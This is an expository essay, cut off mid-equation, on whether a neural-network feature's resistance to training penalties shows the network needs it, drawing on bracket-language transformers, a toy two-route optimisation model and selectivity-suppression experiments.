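# Reading optimisation resistance as evidence that an internal feature is load-bearing

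## What does it mean to say that a network needs an internal feature?

A property inside a neural network shows optimisation resistance if it persists under training that penalises it, or if training removes it only by making the network perform worse. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, are often inclined to read such resistance as a sign that the property is load-bearing, like a wall that can't be removed without something collapsing. Whether that inference is sound depends largely on what it means for a network to need a property.

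### Activations, directions and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the examples below, single brackets), and every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token.

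A list of 64 numbers is also a point in a 64-dimensional space, so we can speak of directions in that space, and many of the properties researchers look for lie along one. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) repeat the classic example, in which the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single direction represents gender. Other properties have different shapes. In some models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a feature is well defined only if it includes the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

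Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens it can draw on, and brings in the weighted average of their activations. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier token in effect copies from it.

The training loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. For a language model, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Two networks with the same loss can still work quite differently inside, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training objective reveals little about how a network meets it.

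### Readable is not the same as used

To find out what a network's activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property of the text. If it predicts well on new examples, the property is readable. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where simple probes for black and white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%.

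But a classifier may be able to read information from a network that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows this clearly with a toy task. A network received two strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at random into half of the strings, always after the first letter, so it had no bearing on the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a separate classifier could tell from its activations, about 90% of the time, whether a string contained a c. Networks with fewer hidden units held less of this useless information, so spare capacity is probably part of the explanation.

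The same gap appears in newer and far larger systems. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm. They found that a probe could explain 95% of the variation in how far the robot had got through its task. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction by an amount corresponding to a fifth of the task further on. Probes on the later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

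A network that handles brackets is a good running example because everything it might track is easy to compute by hand. In a well-formed string, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket still unclosed. Formal-language theorists call the set of all well-formed strings a Dyck language. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, so in ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

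Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket, nested 10 to 18 deep. They could read nesting depth from the activations with a probe, but accuracy did not drop when they ablated depth by deleting the direction the probe had found, without retraining the network. In the second layer, each closing bracket put over 98% of its attention on its matching opener. Blocking that one link reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

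These networks do seem to use depth. When Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions at an earlier point, from the quantities that set the attention weights, attention to the matching opener collapsed. They think the attention step probably uses the readable information, which is left over afterwards.

Whether a network needs a feature also depends on the task. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) uses strings in which several kinds of bracket interleave freely, so a closing bracket is legal whenever at least one bracket of its own kind is open. A network can therefore work out which brackets are legal from the depth of each kind alone. Deleting the probe's depth direction just before the output reduced the share of strings handled without error to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.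 Neither result is conclusive, since *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a new probe can usually still read a property after such a deletion.

### Four claims inside one word

When someone says that a bracket network needs depth, they may mean any of the following.

1. This trained network uses the feature now.
2. The network had to have the feature at some stage of learning.
3. Every network of this kind that reaches this performance has the feature.
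4. Any solution to the task must carry the information, in whatever form.

The claim that a network currently uses a feature is the most modest, and it has the best direct evidence. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with almost all weights held at zero, which left few enough connections to trace by hand. One model had to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One of its attention heads averages a signal for "open bracket" over everything so far and writes the result, in effect the list's depth, into a single activation channel, number 1249. A later head reads that channel and switches on only when the value is high enough. Across their tasks, freezing the few components of such a circuit at their average values severely damaged performance. The bracket account also predicts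 that a very long list will dilute the average and make the model lose track of the nesting. The model does make this mistake, and its errors track the value in channel 1249. This is about as strong as evidence of present use gets, but it concerns one model, although very long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

A network can need a feature while it is learning and stop needing it later. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network spends a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new examples right, and seems to discard the memorised cases as it does so. Nobody can tell whether the network needed to memorise those cases first by examining the finished network, or even by watching one training run. In the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, depth was already readable 5,000 steps into a run of 500,000. It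 might have helped the attention pattern to form, or it might have been a by-product. To find out, one would have to block it while the network was learning.

The claim that every network of a given kind needs a feature is much stronger, and in the bracket case there is good evidence against one version of it. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers from many random starting points on strings with two kinds of bracket. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as randomly generated ones do (an average difference of 2.20 on the paper's measure, against 2.85 for random patterns), and most did not single out the matching opener. The researchers also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate these strings with uniform attention, which weights every available token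 equally, and trained such models to over 99% accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that blocking attention to the matching opener severely impairs the networks they trained, but other networks handle brackets without any such link. Both findings stand because a particular network can rely on a link that networks of its kind don't need. One of the 2026 team's own extra training runs reached comparable accuracy with the specialised attention in a different layer.

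We also need to specify what "this performance" means. *Patterning* (2026) describes a dataset for training networks to judge whether a string of brackets is well formed. The researchers left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ))((. A network can therefore get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by just comparing totals. Comparing totals doesn't require the nesting depth at each position, so whether the network needs depth depends on whether the test includes the missing strings. Even checking the nesting doesn't require a running count, at least for shallow strings. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) analyses a hand-built transformer for nesting up to two deep. The transformer pairs neighbouring brackets, sets those aside, and then pairs each remaining bracket with the nearest one left.

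A feature can also be present in every network without any of them using it. For example, the stray letter c could appear in all networks of a certain size and do nothing in any of them.

The last claim, about information, is a matter for proof more than experiment. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, considered recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep everything they know about the past in a memory of fixed size. With k kinds of bracket and nesting up to m deep, there are k^m different lists of m unclosed brackets, and each calls for a different sequence of closing brackets. A network that confuses two of the lists will sooner or later close the wrong bracket. So its memory must have at least k^m distinguishable states. If it consists of d units holding p bits each, it has 2^(dp) states, which gives

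2^(dp) ≥ k^m, or d ≥ (m log₂ k)/p.

For 20 kinds of bracket and a depth of 10, that is a little over 43 bits. Training cannot get around this bound, but the bound doesn't determine the format, so the list could be stored along neat directions or scrambled across every unit. The bound applies to networks that must compress the past into a fixed memory. A transformer's attention heads can look back at the earlier tokens, so the whole list never has to be stored in one place.

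### The inference and its missing premises

With those distinctions in hand, the reasoning from resistance to need looks like this.

1. Researchers penalised property P while a network was learning a task.
2. P persisted, or P went away and performance on the task fell.
3. Therefore the network needs P for the task.

The conclusion is ambiguous among the four claims. A network trained under a penalty is a new network with its own history, so the experiment is most directly evidence about the learning process and about networks of that kind in general. If the penalised network does the task just as well without P, then not every network of that kind has P, but an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, may still depend on P completely.

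The two possible outcomes are not equally informative, either. Ravichander and colleagues saw this in 2020: if a network keeps its accuracy while the property is truly suppressed, the task does not require that property, whereas a failure to manage this does not show that the property is important. To get from resistance to need, the argument has to lean on at least three premises that usually go unstated:

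- the measure of P captures P itself;
- the optimiser found the best alternative to P that was available;
- the penalty damaged nothing else that the task depends on.

The toy task with the letter c shows how the argument fails when the measure is inaccurate. Ravichander and colleagues trained the network to defeat an adversary, a classifier that was learning to read the c from the network's activations. The adversary ended up doing no better than guessing, which suggested that the c had been removed. But a fresh classifier, trained afterwards, still detected the c at least 94% of the time at every penalty strength they tried, while accuracy on the task stayed at practically 100%. The c was useless for the task, so anyone who took its persistence as proof of need would have wrongly called it load-bearing.

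A measure can also pick up the wrong thing. Klein (2026) gives a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, which can be put in terms of restaurant reviews. One score is 1 for good service and 0 for bad. Another is the same but adds half a point if the food was good. Both rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so they are equally accurate by that test, but only the first measures service alone. Klein also found this problem in practice, using training reviews in which opinions of food and service mostly agreed. The scores of equally accurate "service" probes moved by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service when only the remarks about food changed. A penalty built on such a probe would act on both opinions at once, so any drop in performance could come from either.

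Gradient descent follows the local slope and can easily miss a better network. Wen and colleagues' bracket networks were far from perfect on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, even though the researchers' own theory describes solutions that work at any length. When they added a term to the loss that steered training towards such solutions, performance on long strings improved. Training under a penalty can also miss a better solution. The drop in performance would then reflect a poor search, and the network might not need P at all.

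The remaining worry is that pushing on one property can disturb others, because activations encode many properties at once. Deletion gives some idea of how large this damage can be. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight random directions out of 64 from a bracket network, accuracy fell by about 49 points on average. That was over thirty times the loss from removing the eight directions that best carried the distance between brackets, a property that can be read from the activations. A large drop by itself is therefore very weak evidence about which property was responsible.

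A suppression penalty is an extra term that researchers add to the training loss. It grows with the measured strength of the property they want to suppress, multiplied by a weight chosen in advance. In a bracket network, the measure might be the success of a depth probe or the share of attention that closing brackets give to their openers. Gradient descent lowers the sum of the task loss and the penalty, so it reduces the property wherever doing so lowers the penalty by more than it raises the task loss. Unlike ablation, which removes something from a finished network, the penalty acts during training, so the network can learn another way to do the task. The suppression cost is the difference in final performance between this network and a matched one trained without the penalty.

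## What does the cost of suppressing a feature measure?

A suppression cost compares two networks, so it can't measure a property of either one alone. A model small enough to solve by hand is the easiest place to see what it does measure.

Suppose a network has to output the number 1 and has two routes to it. One route contributes an amount a, the other an amount b, and the output is a + b. The task loss is

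L = ½(1 − a − b)² + ½cb².

The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, and the second penalises the use of route b, with the constant c setting the size of the penalty. At c = 0.01, route b is almost as good as route a. At c = 1 it is a poor substitute, and if c is infinite there is no substitute. Researchers want to suppress route a, so they measure its use by R = ½a² and train the network on L + λR.

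With no penalty, training gives a = 1, b = 0 and a loss of zero, whatever the value of c. The trained network relies entirely on a, and its weights don't show whether b could have replaced a.

### The trade-off curve

Let C(s) be the lowest task loss that any network of the given kind can reach while keeping R at or below s:

C(s) = min L(θ) over all weights θ with R(θ) ≤ s.

Raising s can only add networks to choose from, so it never raises C. Once the limit is loose enough to have no effect, C equals the loss of the best unpenalised network. The gap between C(s) and that loss is the suppression cost under perfect training. The networks that real training finds lie on or above the curve C(s).

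In the two-route network, the best b for a given a is (1 − a)/(1 + c). Putting that into the loss, with a = √(2s), gives

C(s) = ½ · c/(1 + c) · (1 − √(2s))²

for s between 0 and ½. The price c appears only in the factor c/(1 + c), so it sets the height of the curve and leaves its shape alone. At s = 0 the network may not use a at all, and the loss is ½c/(1 + c). That comes to about 0.005 for c = 0.01, 0.25 for c = 1, and 0.5 with no substitute. The cost of removing a completely therefore depends on how good the alternative is, even though the ordinary network uses a to exactly the same extent in all three cases.

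### Reading λ as a price

Researchers who train with a penalty choose λ, and the level s that the network ends up at is a result. At a smooth minimum of L + λR, a tiny change to the weights leaves the sum unchanged to first order. A change that lowers R slightly must therefore raise L by λ times as much, so

dL/dR = −λ.

Training settles at the point where the trade-off curve C(s) has slope −λ. In the two-route network, this condition gives a = c/(c + λ(1 + c)).

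Economists call such a rate a shadow price. Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, credits the idea to Tinbergen in the 1930s and the link with multipliers such as λ to Kantorovich. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives an example in which the objective is in dollars and the limited resource is in kilowatts, so the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. For a suppression penalty, the multiplier is in task loss per unit of the measured property. A report that a feature "survived λ = 10" therefore means little without the units of R. If researchers score attention in per cent instead of as a fraction, the same pressure requires a λ a hundred times smaller.

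The researchers also set the size of the penalty, so it can't be a finding about the feature. The findings are how much of the property remains and how much the network's task loss has risen. The results for the two-route network are below.

| Substitute | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01 | a = 0.09, loss 0.0041 | a = 0.01, loss 0.0049 | a = 0.001, loss 0.0049 | a = 0, loss 0.005 |
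| c = 1 | a = 0.83, loss 0.0069 | a = 0.33, loss 0.11 | a = 0.05, loss 0.23 | a = 0, loss 0.25 |
| none | a = 0.91, loss 0.0041 | a = 0.50, loss 0.125 | a = 0.09, loss 0.41 | a = 0, loss 0.5 |

At λ = 0.1, the network with an excellent substitute and the network with none have practically the same loss, but a has fallen by 91% in the first and 9% in the second. The drop in performance at that single λ is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart, and a fair comparison has to hold the remaining level of the property fixed, or at least report it. The table also shows that λ is the rate at which loss rises for the next small reduction in R, not the average rate over the whole reduction. With c = 1 and λ = 10, reducing R further would raise the loss by about 10 per unit of R, yet removing nearly all of R has so far raised it by only 0.23.

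If a network reaches the global minimum of L + λR, no other network can have a lower sum, so removing the remaining R must add at least λR to the task loss. With c = 1 and λ = 1, the remaining R is about 0.056 and the task loss is 0.111, so complete removal must raise the loss to at least 0.167. The actual loss after complete removal is 0.25. Persistence can therefore be evidence that removal would raise the task loss, but this argument depends on the network having reached the global minimum.

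### Where the price reading breaks down

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called multipliers "fail-safe". Any solution found with them is a true solution, even when the functions have no derivatives, but the method may not find one for every problem. For a suppression penalty, this means that a network that minimises L + λR has the lowest L of any network with the same R. A reply, *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), objected that when the objective is non-convex, there may be no apparent way to combine the solutions for different multipliers into even a reasonable approximation of the desired one.

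Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the objection applies to them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. The task loss is cos x and the strength of the penalised property is sin x. The trade-off curve is a quarter circle, C(s) = √(1 − s²), which bulges away from the origin. For any λ below 1, the penalised loss is lowest at x = π/2, where the property is at full strength and the task loss is zero. For any λ above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, where the property is gone and the task loss is 1.

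No value of λ produces partial removal. The points of partial removal satisfy dL/dR = −λ for a suitable λ, but they are maxima of the penalised loss, so gradient descent moves away from them. An experimenter would see the property persist in full with no increase in L at λ = 0.9, and disappear completely with a large increase in L at λ = 1.1. Neither result would reveal that removing a tenth of the property raises L by only 0.44.

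In general, a fixed penalty can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that weighted sums are especially likely to miss solutions when the outcomes are discrete. This could matter for features that a network either forms or doesn't.

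An alternative is to specify the level s and adjust λ during training, raising it while the network exceeds the limit and lowering it when the network is below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude. The 14 weakest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. The adjusting version hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed penalty. But using the closest of the 20 to estimate the accuracy lost to the requirement would have overstated the loss by ten percentage points.

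Raising λ slowly doesn't necessarily help. *On the structure of regularization paths for piecewise differentiable regularization terms* (2021) gives a non-convex example in which the zero-slope points for all values of λ form two disconnected paths. A network that follows one path as λ rises may never reach better solutions on the other. A smaller problem is that when the loss has kinks, the multiplier may be only an upper bound on the shadow price, as Gao proves for convex losses and some non-convex ones. In one example, any multiplier from 1 to 2 satisfies the conditions for a minimum.

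Stopping training too early can make a feature look more necessary than it is, even in the simplest case. In the two-route network with the low-loss substitute (c = 0.01), a strong enough penalty holds a at zero. If b also starts at zero and each step of gradient descent moves it by a tenth of the slope, the loss is 0.064 after 10 steps, about thirteen times its eventual value, and 0.005 after 50. A researcher who stopped at step 10 would have measured how slowly the network learns to use b, and might have mistaken that for a need for a. Larger networks can also have barriers in the loss that trap the optimiser before it finds the alternative.

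### A ceiling on the cost

The cost of restricting a feature, C(s), cannot legitimately exceed C(0), the cost of discarding the feature and retraining. A network trained from scratch without the feature has R = 0, so it satisfies every limit R ≤ s. The best network under a partial limit is therefore at least as good as the best network without the feature.

The same holds for a penalty of any strength. The best feature-free network has zero penalty, so its value of L + λR is just its task loss. The network that minimises L + λR has a sum no higher than that, so its task loss is no higher either. The proof assumes that networks without the feature score zero on R. If R is the raw accuracy of a depth probe on bracket strings, even a network that ignores depth will score above zero by chance, and researchers would have to subtract that chance accuracy.

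Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves a version of this for prediction rules such as "fire severity never decreases as temperature rises". A model that ignores temperature obeys this rule trivially, so imposing the rule can't hurt performance more than removing temperature and refitting. Kriuk tested this with boosted decision trees on 26,681 wildfire records, scoring the models from 0 to 1 with equal weight on each of three severity classes. The full model used four weather variables and each fire's map coordinates, and scored 0.832. A model with only the coordinates scored 0.703, so any rule about the weather variables could lower the score by at most 0.129. Restricting each weather variable to pushing the prediction in one fixed direction lowered the score by 0.047. When Kriuk removed the coordinates, the same kind of rule lowered the score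 by 0.347, about seven times as much.

The coordinates act as route b here. They carry much of the information in the weather variables, so a model that can use them loses little when a rule restricts those variables. Kriuk calls this shielding. Because of it, a low cost may mean that the rule is right, or only that the model could rely on other inputs. How often an unrestricted model breaks the rule doesn't show which explanation is correct. Kriuk's full model went against the textbook directions about 48% of the time, yet the cost of enforcing them was only 0.05.

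The ceiling also gives researchers a check on their own training. If a penalised network does clearly worse than one trained without the feature, the penalised run has missed a solution that is known to exist. Some reversals are just noise. Kriuk made 318 comparisons in which theory fixed the order of the two models, and 18 came out reversed, by as much as 0.022. The true noise is probably larger, because every run used the same random seed. Four of the 21 costs in the main results were smaller than 0.022, so they are inconclusive. One set-up gave a cost of −0.014, meaning the restricted model did better on held-out fires. A restriction can improve performance on new data by preventing overfitting, and the ceiling strictly applies only to the best possible models under the score being compared.

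### Present reliance and the price of a replacement

Ablation gives a very different result in the two-route network. Setting a to zero in the ordinary trained network, without retraining, leaves both a and b at 0, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 whether the substitute is excellent, poor or missing. The derivative of the loss with respect to a at the trained optimum is −(1 − a − b), which is 0 in every case, so a method based only on that gradient would rate route a as unimportant.

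| Substitute | Ablate a | Gradient at a = 1 | Suppress a fully and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| c = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The suppression cost measures how much worse the best network without *a* performs, whereas ablation measures the damage from removing *a* without retraining from a network that relies on it for everything. The ablated network is one of the networks without *a*, so under perfect training the suppression cost can't exceed the damage from ablation. The two are equal only if retraining can't improve on the ablated network.

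The bracket networks described earlier probably show this gap on a larger scale, since some depended on attention from closing brackets to their openers and others performed well without it. So a link that one network relies on heavily might be very easy to suppress during training.

Statisticians drew the same distinction for input variables. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model reliance as how much worse a trained model performs when a variable is scrambled. It defines algorithm reliance as the difference in performance between a model fitted with the variable and one refitted without it, and notes that algorithm reliance doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tests importance scores by removing inputs and retraining, so it has the same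 limitation, because the scores describe the original network rather than the retrained one.

Fisher and colleagues also consider every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's, and look for the one that relies on the variable least. If even that model relies on it heavily, every good model must. Their measure is closely related to the trade-off curve C(s), but it limits the loss and minimises the reliance, whereas C(s) fixes the property and minimises the loss. In the two-route network, a tolerance of 0.005 allows a to fall to zero when c = 0.01, but only to 0.9 when there is no substitute. They could compute their measure for some simpler kinds of model, but in 2018 they described computing it for neural networks as an open problem. A penalised training run can be seen as a rough attempt to do so, though it isn't guaranteed to find the least reliant model.

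There is some direct evidence that relevance and replaceability diverge in trained networks. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied channels, the separate filters in each layer of an image classifier. They measured how much each channel's activity was related to the correct answer, how much of the input's variation it captured, and how far it overlapped with other channels in its layer. Across three kinds of network, the correlation between capturing input variation and being related to the answer was about 0.01. In untrained versions of two of them it was about 0.7, so the divergence develops during training.

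Scores based on input capture and overlap predicted which channels could be removed more reliably than scores based on relevance to the answer, although weight size alone did about as well in some networks. These results concern replacement by existing channels. Under a penalty applied throughout training, the network can also develop a replacement that the ordinary network never had, as in route b.

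### Four possible outcomes

When researchers penalise a property, it either falls or stays, and performance either holds or drops.

If the property falls and performance holds, we can conclude that networks of this kind don't need the property at its earlier level, even if an ordinary network relies on it completely. This is the firmest of the four conclusions. A better optimiser could not overturn it, but a better measure of the property could.

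If the property falls and performance drops, the drop is an upper limit on the performance lost with the best substitute, since better training could only reduce it. The researchers can say that they found no replacement with a small drop, but how strongly this suggests that the feature is needed depends on how thoroughly they searched. They can reasonably say that even the best substitute causes a large drop only if longer training, other random seeds and a network trained from scratch without the feature all give similar results.

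When the property stays and performance holds, the penalty may have been too weak. At λ = 0.1, the two-route network with no substitute keeps 91% of a and loses almost no performance, and the network with c = 1 does much the same. If training has reached the minimum, removing what remains would raise the task loss by at least λR, which is a useful bound when λ is large. Otherwise, persistence is very weak evidence that the property is load-bearing, as with the stray letter c in the earlier toy task.

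The last combination, in which the property stays and performance drops, is a sign that training went wrong rather than of strong resistance. The ordinary network has the same amount of the property and a lower task loss, so its total L + λR is lower too. The penalised run therefore ended at a worse solution than the ordinary network. The same check works when the property falls a little. If the rise in training loss is greater than λ times the fall in R, the run has not found the minimum, and its suppression cost is too high to be attributed to the feature alone.

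## What happened when networks were trained with such a penalty?

A penalty can remove a property with little effect on performance, but it can also remove a capability. In 2020, researchers at Facebook suppressed a conspicuous property of image classifiers with little or no loss of accuracy. In 2023, another team suppressed an attention pattern in a language model, and the model became worse at grammar. Both teams used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so the experiments are now more useful as tests of the method than as evidence about current systems.

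### Suppressing class selectivity

Many units in an image classifier respond more strongly to one class of image than to others, a preference called class selectivity. If a unit is active for cats and rarely for anything else, it's natural to assume that the network needs it to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested that assumption by penalising class selectivity during training.

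Their measure starts from a unit's average activation for each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, the selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when a unit never activates. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If the average is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else, the score is 0.5. A unit that carries some information about many classes gets a low score, so the index measures how neatly class information is divided among units and not how much of it there is.

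The index has a derivative, so gradient descent can act on it directly. The researchers trained on

loss = classification loss + λ × (mean SI),

although they wrote the strength as α, with the opposite sign. They averaged the index within each layer before averaging across layers, so that layers with many units didn't dominate. They exempted the output layer, which has to be selective because its units stand for the classes.

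They used three convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. They trained ResNet18 to classify small photographs from Tiny ImageNet into 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 to classify CIFAR10 images into ten. For every penalty strength, they trained 20 copies with different random seeds.

| Network | Selectivity, no penalty | Selectivity, with penalty | Test accuracy |
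|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 5 times lower | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | fell by about 1% |

Class selectivity fell and performance held, so these networks don't need as much selectivity as they normally learn. ResNet18 did better with less of it, and its accuracy suffered only when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

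ResNet18's gain was on new images, so it doesn't contradict the trade-off curve. The penalty may simply have reduced overfitting.

Some of the penalised networks also learned more slowly, taking about 51 passes through the training data to reach 95% of their best accuracy, compared with about 35 for an ordinary ResNet18. Stopping both at 35 passes could therefore have exaggerated how much suppression reduced accuracy.

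The effect also depended on which layers the researchers penalised. Penalising only the first three improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. When they penalised only the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a percentage point, and only over a narrow range of penalty strengths, while ResNet20 got worse. This makes sense because the last layers feed an output that separates the classes.

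The effect of reducing selectivity also depends on the capability being tested. In a summary of this line of research, Meta AI (2020) reported that less selective networks coped better with blur and noise but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images. Selectivity could therefore harm one kind of robustness and be load-bearing for another, and measuring accuracy only on clean test images would miss both effects.

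### Had the selectivity only been spread across units?

A network could satisfy this penalty without changing much. Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to dogs. The network could replace them with one unit whose activation is 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and another with those values reversed. Each unit's selectivity drops from 1 to 1/3. But twice the first activation minus the second is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, so the next layer can still use a perfectly selective cat signal.

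Leavitt and Morcos looked for this kind of spreading in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for comparing two sets of activations. It ignores any difference that a rotation or similar linear change could undo, so it would find no change in the cat and dog example.

Even identically trained networks differ somewhat, so the researchers used the distances among penalised networks as a baseline. For each penalty strength, they compared the 20 penalised networks with one another (190 pairs) and with each ordinary network (400 pairs). If the penalty had merely spread selectivity across units, the two sets of distances should have been about the same. Instead, the penalised networks were further from the ordinary ones than from one another at every strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The gap grew with the penalty.

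That result rules out a purely linear reshuffle, but it doesn't identify what else changed. In the other, more direct check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity, using one set of images for the search and another for the measurement. Such a search should recover much of the hidden selectivity in the cat and dog example. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity along directions in general as well as in single units.

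In the last two convolutional layers of both ResNets, however, the maximum was nearly the same at all penalty strengths. In those layers the networks apparently kept selective directions but stopped lining them up with individual units. The safest conclusion is therefore the narrow one the researchers emphasise, that image classifiers don't need class selectivity in individual units.

Neither check was designed to find a non-linear replacement. The penalised networks still classify most CIFAR10 images correctly, so the information about class must survive in some form. The experiment shows that networks can do without a particular format for this information, which is compatible with the claim that any solution has to carry it.

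A low average can also hide a minority of highly selective units. The index runs from 0 to 1, so a mean of 0.09 (roughly where ResNet20 was after the 2.5-fold reduction that didn't lower accuracy) would allow up to 9% of the units in a typical layer to be fully selective. After the 20-fold reduction, about 1% still could be.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares neurons that recur across separately trained language models with neurons that don't. The recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, meaning their output concentrates on fewer words, while the selectivity of the rest stays close to zero. A penalty on the average selectivity of both groups could therefore leave the recurring neurons largely intact.

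It's also unclear whether the 2020 result carries over to language models. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) presents a method for inhibiting monosemantic neurons, those that respond to a single concept, during training. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) argues for encouraging monosemanticity instead. Its researchers trained models on human preferences with an added term that pushed features to be less correlated, which they treat as a stand-in for monosemanticity, and results improved on three datasets. This isn't a failed replication of the 2020 result, because their measure differs from the selectivity index, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume language models can do without selectivity just because ResNet20 could.

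### Why not just remove the selective units?

Several earlier researchers had deleted selective units from trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos instead applied a penalty during training, because they argue that deletion can't show whether selective units are beneficial or whether the network had to learn them. The rest of a trained network developed with the unit in place, so deletion shows only what happens when a unit is removed after the network has adapted to it.

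Deletion can also make an important property look useless, because if several units carry the same signal, removing any one of them has little effect. The earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about selective units, and Leavitt and Morcos think reliance on deletion may be the reason.

Their argument is convincing up to a point, but it applies in both directions. As in the two-route network, we can't tell from a low suppression cost whether an ordinary ResNet20 relies on its selective units. We also can't use a penalty of constant strength to distinguish between stages of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that a strong version of the same penalty harmed a larger network only if it was active from the start of training.

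### Suppressing grammatical attention

The language-model experiment used BERT, an early transformer trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage. About 15% of the tokens are hidden, and BERT can use the text both before and after each one to predict it.

In BERT, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One may link adjectives to the nouns they describe, and another may link verbs to their objects. If "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, these heads would draw on "builds" and "ugly" to predict it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure (SAS) in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.

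They measured it using the standard grammatical analysis in which each word depends on one other word, its parent. For each type of relation, they found the attention head whose strongest attention most often linked a word to its parent. The SAS score is the share of words, across all types of relation, that these heads link correctly.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing would score 0.5.

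In ordinary training, SAS appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply, and a jump in BLiMP scores soon followed. That order suggests that grammar depends on SAS, but something else could have caused both. Also, across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, those with stronger SAS were no better at grammar. To test whether grammar depends on SAS, the researchers had to intervene in training.

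They trained on

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i, j),

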